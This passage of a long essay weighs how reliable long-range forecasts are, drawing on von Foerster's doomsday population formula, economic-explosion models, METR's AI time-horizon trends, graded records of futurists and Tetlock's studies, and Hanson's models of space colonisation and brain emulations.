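When the S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is always below the exponential by roughly the same percentage. At 91, both figures are 9%. Someone whose measurements are accurate to within 10% therefore can't tell the curves apart until the quantity has grown almost a hundredfold. If the ceiling were a million, the curves would differ at that stage by only one part in ten thousand.

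This is a more practical version of the problem with grue emeralds, because S-curves are common in nature. A population of fruit flies in a bottle grows quickly at first, then levels off as the bottle gets crowded.

### A population formula that worked for thirty years

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* that sent the world's population to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of population over about two thousand years:

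*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The authors were partly joking, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but they defended the mathematics when other scientists attacked it.

They also had a reason for choosing this kind of curve. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but people communicate and cooperate, so the model assumes that a larger population gets better at overcoming hazards and producing what it needs, and then grows even faster. The resulting equation is almost the same as Kremer's.

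"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives a margin of 5.5 years either side of its date. It also calculates that, with the formula and the data of their own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors show only that population had kept following the curve, not that knowledge of when the event will happen was improving.

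The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with the population milestones and dates in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The last figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
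| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For decades the formula's only obvious fault was that its predictions were slightly too low. Umpleby titled a 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, but SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it started to fall behind around 1993.

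The formula failed because it left out why population had been growing. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that people weren't having many more children than before, but were keeping more of them alive. That kind of growth eventually ends, because death rates can fall only so far and parents usually have fewer children when they expect most of them to live. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate by half, and SciTechDaily reports that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

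The change was visible in the growth rate well before 1993. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% for 1968, 2.1% for 1980, and more each year after that. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the actual peak at 2.1% in 1968. (IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts it at about 2.3% in 1963.) By 1980 the rate had been falling for at least twelve years when it should have been rising, even though the total was still above the formula's prediction.

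Spears says that experts at the time knew there was no reason to expect such fast growth to continue, and some of them wrote to *Science* calling the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Yet the economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay for *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that the formula was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s. The critics understood better why growth would have to slow, but they would have made better forecasts with the formula for about twenty years.

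### One history, several endings

Even with more data, more than one curve fits past population growth. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* fits population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and from about 1700 a curve like von Foerster's that reaches infinity in 2030. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive graph, moves the date to around 2100 and still gets a reasonable fit by changing the exponent. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a term for limited resources and can also be made to fit.

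The physicist Gregory Benford had made a similar point about the Singularity at the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that there is always one. He was surely right that something will prevent an infinite population. But this doesn't help much with the forecast, because growth could stop at ten billion people or at a trillion.

The starting date also matters. Birchenall calculated that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He also described a scenario in which the whole world loses 0.77% of its people every year, as Japan does now, until nobody is left. Extending recent trends can therefore produce a forecast of zero people or infinitely many. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) instead projects that the population will peak at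 about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### An infinite economy in 2047

Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did a similar exercise with world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On average, the economy grew faster as it got larger. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. A curve like von Foerster's fits this history very well, and it also goes to infinity.

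Roodman thought a more realistic model might make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. He added random shocks, to represent events such as the Black Death and the Great Depression, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In some of them the economy took off before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. But when he started the simulations from 2019, infinite output was almost certain. The median year was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output would never explode was one in 10⁶⁹.

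Output can't become infinite, so that last figure can't be the probability of a real event. Roodman's calculation allows for random events and imprecise data, but not for the possibility that the formula has the wrong form. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years had the same fault, and a margin of error calculated within a model can be very small even when the model is about to fail.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date, simulating what might come next, and comparing the simulations with what happened. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90%. All four data points since 1990 were unusually low. So the industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. Roodman thought that a system which grows faster as it gets larger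 is unstable, and that it could end in an explosion, a collapse or some mixture of both. He didn't conclude that an explosion was nearly certain.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. For most of the past 10,000 years, population and technology drove each other up, as in Kremer's model. Then families began having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. If machines could do the work of people, including having ideas, the loop might start again, because an economy can use extra output to build more machines. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year explosive. At that rate the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with the nineteen it took after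 2000.

Nordhaus's main question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, final version 2021) is how easily information can replace the other inputs to production. If computers can do nine hours of a ten-hour job, even infinitely fast computers would make the job only ten times quicker, because someone still has to do the last hour. If computers could do that hour too, the limit would disappear.

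*[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises several tests that Nordhaus derived from his model. Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital owners' share of income should also rise towards 100%. Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity was not near, which according to the link post means not before 2100.

The tests are good evidence of whether an explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. If machines can't yet replace most workers, productivity and the capital share will look ordinary, whether machines that can do so are ten years away or two hundred. Nordhaus's data also predate today's AI systems. His results cast doubt on claims that the economy was already taking off in the 2010s, but they don't rule out Davidson's loop.

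In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) argues that the same acceleration began a terminal phase of human existence. He dates the start of the industrial revolution to about 1700, when Yakovenko's population curve also turns sharply upwards, and compares the growth that followed to a cancer developing through several stages. Davidson and Naudé can both accept the historical figures, so they must disagree about what drives growth and what it does to society.

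### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a trend for AI that shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. It measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task that the system completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Over the whole series, which begins in 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days. Two more years at each rate would give

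320 minutes × 2^(730/196) ≈ 70 hours

320 minutes × 2^(730/89) ≈ 1,600 hours

At forty hours a week, 70 hours of work takes a person less than two weeks, and 1,600 hours takes forty weeks. Both forecasts extrapolate exponential growth from the same measurement. They differ more than twentyfold because one is based on seven years of history and the other on two.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reports a correction to these figures that lowers the values for recent models by up to 20% and makes the recent trend slightly less steep. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

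The newest systems have reached this limit. In March 2026, about four months after the release of Opus 4.5, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours. Over four months, the slower trend would take the horizon from 320 minutes to about 8 hours and the faster one to about 14, so the result favours the faster trend. But this is only one model, and its horizon is at the edge of what METR can measure. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a doubling roughly every four months, which would give about 340 hours after two years, still nearly five times the slower forecast.

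We can't tell from any of this when the trend will bend. If it is an S-curve, the ceiling could be too far away to show up in any measurement so far.

### What can decide between curves

If two curves fit the data equally well, the data give no reason to change how likely we thought each one was, but that doesn't make the curves equally likely. Someone who gave the S-curve a 90% chance beforehand, perhaps because she was studying flies in a bottle, should still give it 90% as long as both curves fit equally well.

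Once the curves begin to separate, she can learn from the difference. Suppose her measurements are typically off by 7%, with errors that follow a bell curve. When the exponential would be at 10, a single measurement is almost no help in telling which curve is right. When it would be at 100, a measurement of 91 is about 2.3 times as likely under the S-curve as under the exponential. If she had given the S-curve a 50% chance, she should now give it about 70%, and if she had given it 90%, about 95%. By the time the exponential would be at 1,000, one measurement is enough to tell which curve is right.

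A forecaster's starting probabilities should depend on what produces the growth. In 1960, the population was growing because death rates were falling, and they could not fall forever. For AI, she would have to ask what has been shortening the doubling time. If the main cause is that companies spend more on computers every year, progress should slow when they can no longer increase their spending. If AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, she has a reason to expect the faster trend to continue or even speed up.

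Known limits help too, but people often apply them too broadly. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* explains that Moore's law started to break down because parts of a transistor were approaching the width of a few atoms. This is an excellent reason to expect transistors to stop shrinking, but a weaker reason to expect computing power to stop growing. The article also notes that Kurzweil found the same doubling in four earlier technologies, each of which was replaced by the next.

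If a limit turns out to be a thousand times higher than expected, exponential growth needs only ten more doublings to reach it. That would take four centuries for a population that doubles every forty years, but less than two and a half years for METR's horizon if it doubles every 89 days. So a forecaster who is badly wrong about the limits of AI might be only slightly wrong about when progress reaches them, provided the doubling time is right.

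The Singularity could change what drives population growth. The UN's projected peak depends on how many children parents choose to have. If people learned to run human minds on computers and copy them, the number of minds could grow as fast as people could build the computers, and would depend little on birth rates. Someone who thinks this has a 10% chance of happening by the 2080s should assign some probability to a population far above 10.3 billion, while still treating the UN's figure as a good guide if it doesn't happen.

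## How accurate have forecasts over decades been?

We can partly check Eugene Leitl's claim that most past predictions now look ludicrous, because people have published long-range forecasts for well over a century and researchers have graded some of them.

An early study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped very little, and expertise in the relevant field didn't help at all. Predictions about the effects of new technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

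In Wise's sample, predictions of no change were also about as accurate as predictions of change, even though forecasters often treat no change as the safe choice. One possible reason is that people rarely predict that something will stay the same unless others expect it to change.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned professional futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) graded the list and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely.

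According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight people with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

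The economist John Kay thinks someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far more change in materials, transport and medicines than occurred, and too little only in electronics.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6, so they must have given everything on the main list more than 5/6. If we generously assume exactly 5/6 for each, their average log score is

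0.45 × ln(5/6) + 0.55 × ln(1/6) ≈ −1.07

Someone who knew nothing about the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list and gave each a 50% chance would have scored −0.69, which is better than Kahn and Wiener did.

But that person would have needed Kahn and Wiener's list. Most imaginable inventions will never be made, and a list drawn up at random would surely have contained far fewer than 45 successes. So Kahn and Wiener did know something about the year 2000, though they badly overestimated how much.

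### Who does the grading

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to examine forecasters whom nobody could accuse him of choosing for their successes. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, not their accuracy. According to *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction for predictions about technology, marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead. "Difficult" predictions are those rated 4 or 5, which went beyond existing trends or were unusually detailed.

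| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel.

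Karnofsky judged the three "mediocre" as a group but not hopeless, though he admits there is no benchmark for a good score. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb usually filled the gap with the same author's average, so the figures are a poor guide to whether anyone can predict *when* something will happen.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to grade. Of the predictions he could grade, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

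Kurzweil's record shows how much depends on the grader:

- Kurzweil claims an accuracy of 86%.
- Luu checked a list that an article repeating this claim had cited, and got 7%.
- One assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false.
- A later assessment of his 1999 predictions about 2019 found almost three false or weakly false for each one that was at least weakly true.

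These figures cover different sets of predictions, so they don't all contradict one another. But 86% and 7% are so far apart that anyone quoting Kurzweil's accuracy should say who graded it and how. The last two assessments are easier to compare, and suggest that his predictions were much less accurate over twenty years than over ten, although those for 2019 may also have been bolder.

*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* objects that Karnofsky needed a very generous reading of those two assessments to call Kurzweil's record acceptable. *Assessing Kurzweil* defends the generous reading. It argues that the predictions weren't yes-or-no questions, so even 30% true is much better than chance, and that Kurzweil is a decent forecaster who is very bad at judging himself. That seems a fair answer to the claim that such forecasts contain no information, but it is less helpful for deciding which of his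 future predictions to act on.

Luu did find some people with better records, but he chose them from memory, so he may have picked ones who were lucky. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, mostly looking five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets, mainly by betting against other people's wild claims. He won one of them, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by only a month, as Britain left on 31 January 2020. Caplan's method is a good way to win bets, but as Luu points out, it will never predict a big change until that change is already very likely.

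In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence and concluded that the old forecasting exercises can teach us very little. Many forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they often had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check. Their forecasts also usually lacked a simple baseline for comparison, such as extending a trend or polling educated people.

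Some forecasts were clear enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 4% of the true figure. But population changes slowly, and most people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, so this success is weak evidence that harder questions can be forecast.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who doubted that anyone could forecast politics ten years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of forecasters for probabilities of events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

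One set of questions covered which countries or groups would declare themselves nuclear powers after a verified test. Another, used only in 1997, covered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants counted as experts if they said they had worked or written on the topic. There were four experts in 1988, and in 1997 there were eleven on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

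The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Tetlock and his colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One was to always predict no change. The other was to give every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

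| Topic | Years ahead | Always "no change" | True average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

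On nuclear weapons, experts beat both simple rules at ten and 25 years, and beat the non-experts too. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, the experts also beat both rules but did no better than the non-experts.

We can estimate how fast skill fades by comparing the experts' error with the second rule's. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was lower by about two thirds at ten years and by half at 25. On borders, it was lower by over a third at ten years but by only about an eighth at 25. These fractions are rough because the scores are rounded. They suggest that skill can last for 25 years on some topics, while on others most of it can disappear in that time.

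*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023) suggests that expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear proliferation, but not borders, because proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss important facts. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that the nuclear experts raised fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings, no matter how high a probability had to be to count as a warning. On borders, neither group was better at every threshold.

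Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They chose questions about things that change slowly to give forecasters a chance of being accurate, and they describe 1997 to 2022 as a placid period. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero.

The forecasts can also be scored against only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened, the non-experts would have scored better, even though neither group's reasoning would have been different. Records from quiet times favour people who don't expect upheavals, which is a problem if we use those records to choose whom to believe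 about the Singularity.

### Do forecasts about AI err in one direction?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. Many of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were hard to distinguish from those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed looked much like those that had already failed.

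This is a reason to doubt any single expert's date for human-level AI. It doesn't show that predictors are biased towards early dates, though. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so only predictions that were too early could have failed by then.

Questions with a fixed deadline don't have this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a four-month tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes about half of them as experts on the risks and half as "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. Participants worked in stages and earned rewards for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

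By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The institute's later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests:

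| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These three mistakes aren't independent, because the same language models improved on all three tests. Still, the superforecasters were further off each time, even though they had better records. They developed their skill mostly on questions about politics and economics over the next few months, where expecting little change is usually right.

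The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a regular panel of AI experts in 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it says that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the expected date of "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the earlier forecast was too early, because an expected date can move later just because time passes and the event hasn't happened. Suppose a forecaster is sure that something will happen between the start of 2026 and the end of 2035, and thinks every moment in between is equally likely. Her median date is the start of 2031. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, nine years are left, and her median moves six months later, to the middle of 2031.

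Forecasters could also be too pessimistic about test scores and too optimistic about arrival dates at the same time. A test measures one ability, but to count as weakly general on Metaculus, a single system has to hold a convincing conversation with a judge, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on school mathematics and learn an old video game. Somebody also has to run the trial before the system can count.

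Forecasters give different arrival dates partly because they are forecasting different things. The earliest dates below come from *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The Decoder (May 2026) reported the next forecast, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Metaculus dates come from its list of questions in July 2026. The last row comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026).

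| Source | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI that programs better than the best humans, then superintelligence | March 2027, then about the end of 2027 |
| Clark | AI that builds its own successor without human involvement | about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first "general AI system", which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
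| Expert panel | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

*AI 2027* describes one possible scenario and doesn't present its dates as median forecasts. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on arrival before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would give about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier, 2047.

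None of these forecasts has been tested yet. As of October 2026, the first date in *AI 2027* is five months away. If no such programmer exists by then, we will learn something about the scenario but very little about 2050.

### Condorcet and Malthus

The closest examples we have of forecasts across a transformation may be those written as the industrial revolution began. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, predicted steady progress in knowledge, health and equality in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795, a year after his death. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would prevent most of this progress.

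Condorcet expected slavery to end, colonies to become independent and women to gain equal rights. He thought the mathematics of probability would make it possible to insure people against poverty in old age. He expected farmers to feed more people from less land, and average lifespans to keep rising with no limit that anyone could name. Much of this happened. A child born in France in the 1790s could expect to live roughly thirty years, compared with over eighty today.

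He was wrong about other things. He thought nations would become more equal, but over the following century the industrial countries grew far richer than the rest and conquered much of Africa and Asia. He also expected war to die out and scholars to adopt a universal language.

Malthus took Britain's population to be seven million and supposed that it could double every 25 years, while food production might at best rise by enough to feed another seven million people in each of those periods. After a century there would be food for 35 million people, but unchecked growth would have produced 112 million. He concluded that misery or vice, such as famine, disease and war, would always hold the population down, and that most people would stay poor.

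In 1901 the census counted about 37 million people in Great Britain, slightly more than Malthus thought the island could feed. By then Britain imported much of its food, and most people lived far better than their great-grandparents. Malthus's starting figure for the population was too low, since the first census, in 1801, found over ten million. But his biggest mistake was failing to foresee that parents would have fewer children as they grew richer. Condorcet had expected people to limit births once they understood that they had duties to children not yet born. Malthus dismissed this suggestion as immoral.

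Malthus's view of lifespans has held up better than the view he argued against. He argued that human lifespans could have a limit even if nobody knew exactly what it was. Breeders had produced sheep with small heads, and nobody could say exactly how small the heads might become, but that didn't mean they could shrink for ever. The average lifespan has since more than doubled, but the longest lifespans have increased much less.

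Two intelligent people made opposite forecasts at almost the same time, and each was right about some things. They did much better than we would expect if nothing about the industrial world could be known in advance. But neither foresaw an economy built on coal and factories, and Condorcet gave no dates. Frenchwomen first voted in 1945, and a reader of his in 1795 could not have known whether to expect that in ten years or three hundred.

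Condorcet and Malthus also look like better forecasters in hindsight than they were. We remember them because people still debate the same questions, and when two writers make opposite predictions, one is likely to look wise. The chemist Joseph Priestley told his congregation in 1794 that the French Revolution might be the start of the upheavals foretold in the Bible, and nobody cites him as a forecaster. A fair test would need a random sample of predictions from the 1790s, graded by someone who didn't know which writers had become famous.

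### No record of superhuman minds

The people of 1901 had much the same bodies and brains as those of 1795. They still had to eat, raise children and grow old, so forecasts about food, births and pensions still made sense a century later. Every other record here is also limited to forecasts about human societies. Tetlock's experts, for example, relied on knowing what governments want and how they respond to threats, and people ran all of those governments.

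Nobody can have a record of forecasting a world run by minds smarter than ours until such a world exists. We therefore can't assume that anyone would forecast as well across the Singularity as the nuclear experts did over 25 years, or that all the experts' skill would become useless. How much of their skill would remain useful depends on which of the things they relied on would still be true afterwards.

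## What would still hold in a transformed society?

The laws of physics should still hold after superintelligence arrives, though governments may not survive it. Several writers have looked for other regularities that would hold even among minds very unlike ours, but those that predict more usually depend on more assumptions.

### Limits on any machine

At the 1998 symposium, Nielsen gave examples of limits that would apply even to an AI that dominated every area of life. The best known is that signals can't travel faster than light. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send a faster signal could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and several reasons to think it isn't.

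The light-speed limit partly answers one of Hanson's questions about 2098, how far the descendants would live from their ancestor's home. Nobody had settled beyond Earth by 1998, so none of them can be more than about 100 light years away in 2098. A forecaster can be almost certain of that, but the descendants could still live anywhere from the next street to another star.

In another of Nielsen's examples, two groups of physicists noticed in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future machines without discovering new physics. Such limits are easy to overstate, though. This one doesn't stop anyone from copying an AI, because a computer stores programs as ordinary numbers.

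Some limits come from mathematics. One problem, Succinct Circuit Value, is to work out the output of a network of logic gates, the basic parts of a computer, from a short description of the network. A description a few pages long can specify more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. (They widely believe the same is true of quantum computers but haven't proved it, although Nielsen said that the proof covers them too.) A superintelligence could still solve many particular cases, or might never need to solve the hard ones.

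These predictions could fail if the physics they rely on is wrong, which is unlikely. Their main weakness is that we can learn so little about society from them.

### Settlers in a hurry

Hanson told the Extropians that he had mathematical predictions about life after the Singularity. He was referring to *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), his model of how a civilisation spreads between the stars. In the model, colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while, and launch more seeds. An oasis belongs to whoever gets there first.

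Suppose the oases are ten light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. Colonists who wait 30 years before launching again advance 200 light years in a thousand years. Those who wait only 20 years advance 250 light years and claim every oasis on the frontier first. Even if nearly all the original colonists were patient, the frontier would eventually belong to descendants of the hasty ones.

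Haste has a limit, because a young colony can't afford many seeds. Hanson writes the expected number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier as

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is what the colony can spend on seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Colonists can't keep going if *G* is below 1. If *G* is above 1, some of them can launch a little earlier, accept fewer surviving seeds and pull ahead. So at the frontier *G* settles at exactly 1. However fast the colonies grow, on average only one seed from each survives to found another.

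The model also predicts that colonists will put a lot of resources into making their seeds tough. If one in a trillion plain seeds survives the dust between the stars, one in a million survives when the seeds penetrate dust twice as well. The model further predicts that a region settled long ago could look almost empty, with many resources unused, because most of the colonists have moved on and any stragglers are hurrying to catch up.

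Hanson reaches these conclusions without knowing what the first colonists want, but he must assume that their values vary or can change, that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to work. *Space races* questions the last assumption. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. If a civilisation can instead send probes directly to very distant places, there will be few generations, and its original goals may persist.

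Selection may also matter less if hasty colonists are only slightly faster than others. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) gives the example of two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Suppose they start 1,000 light years apart and the Locusts are 1% faster. If every star goes to whoever arrives first, the Eudaimonians get a sphere about 100,000 light years across, roughly the width of our galaxy, and the Locusts get everything else they can reach. But if both travel so close to the speed of light that the Locusts are faster by only one part in a million, the Eudaimonians' sphere is a billion light years across.

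Hanson (2008) accepts that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Biologists can predict a good deal from selection because creatures compete with little large-scale coordination. A government that controlled every launch could choose to wait, and a forecaster would then need to know what it wanted.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Assadi identifies three things that could prevent a repeat: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or weapons that favour defenders so heavily that each place can ignore its rivals.

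Someone could give a world government a 40% chance, strong agreements a 30% chance if there is no such government, and a decisive advantage for defenders a 50% chance if there are neither. The chance that all three are missing is then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%

If competition always wins without them, an evolutionary future is at least that likely. The inputs are only illustrative, but Assadi argues that a person must be very confident in at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

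### The economics of copied workers

Hanson made much more detailed predictions in *The Age of Em*, a book about a world in which people can scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or "ems". He predicts that ems will work for subsistence wages, live in vast virtual cities, form clans of copies of the same person, and hold religious attitudes like those of farming societies. He thinks the economy might double every month.

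The prediction about wages needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose it costs $2 an hour to run an em that can earn $20. Whoever makes another copy gains $18 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $2. This holds whatever ems are like, provided they can do the work, anyone can copy them, and nobody limits the number of copies. A law against copying, or an owner who kept the best workers scarce, could hold wages up.

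Hanson's other predictions are less secure. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), pointed out that Hanson expects all ems to be copied from a tiny, hand-picked group of humans, but bases his reasoning about them on how ordinary humans behave. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he wrote in another Econlib post, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Yet he nearly agreed with Hanson about wages, and an Econlib post about their conversation accepts that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist.

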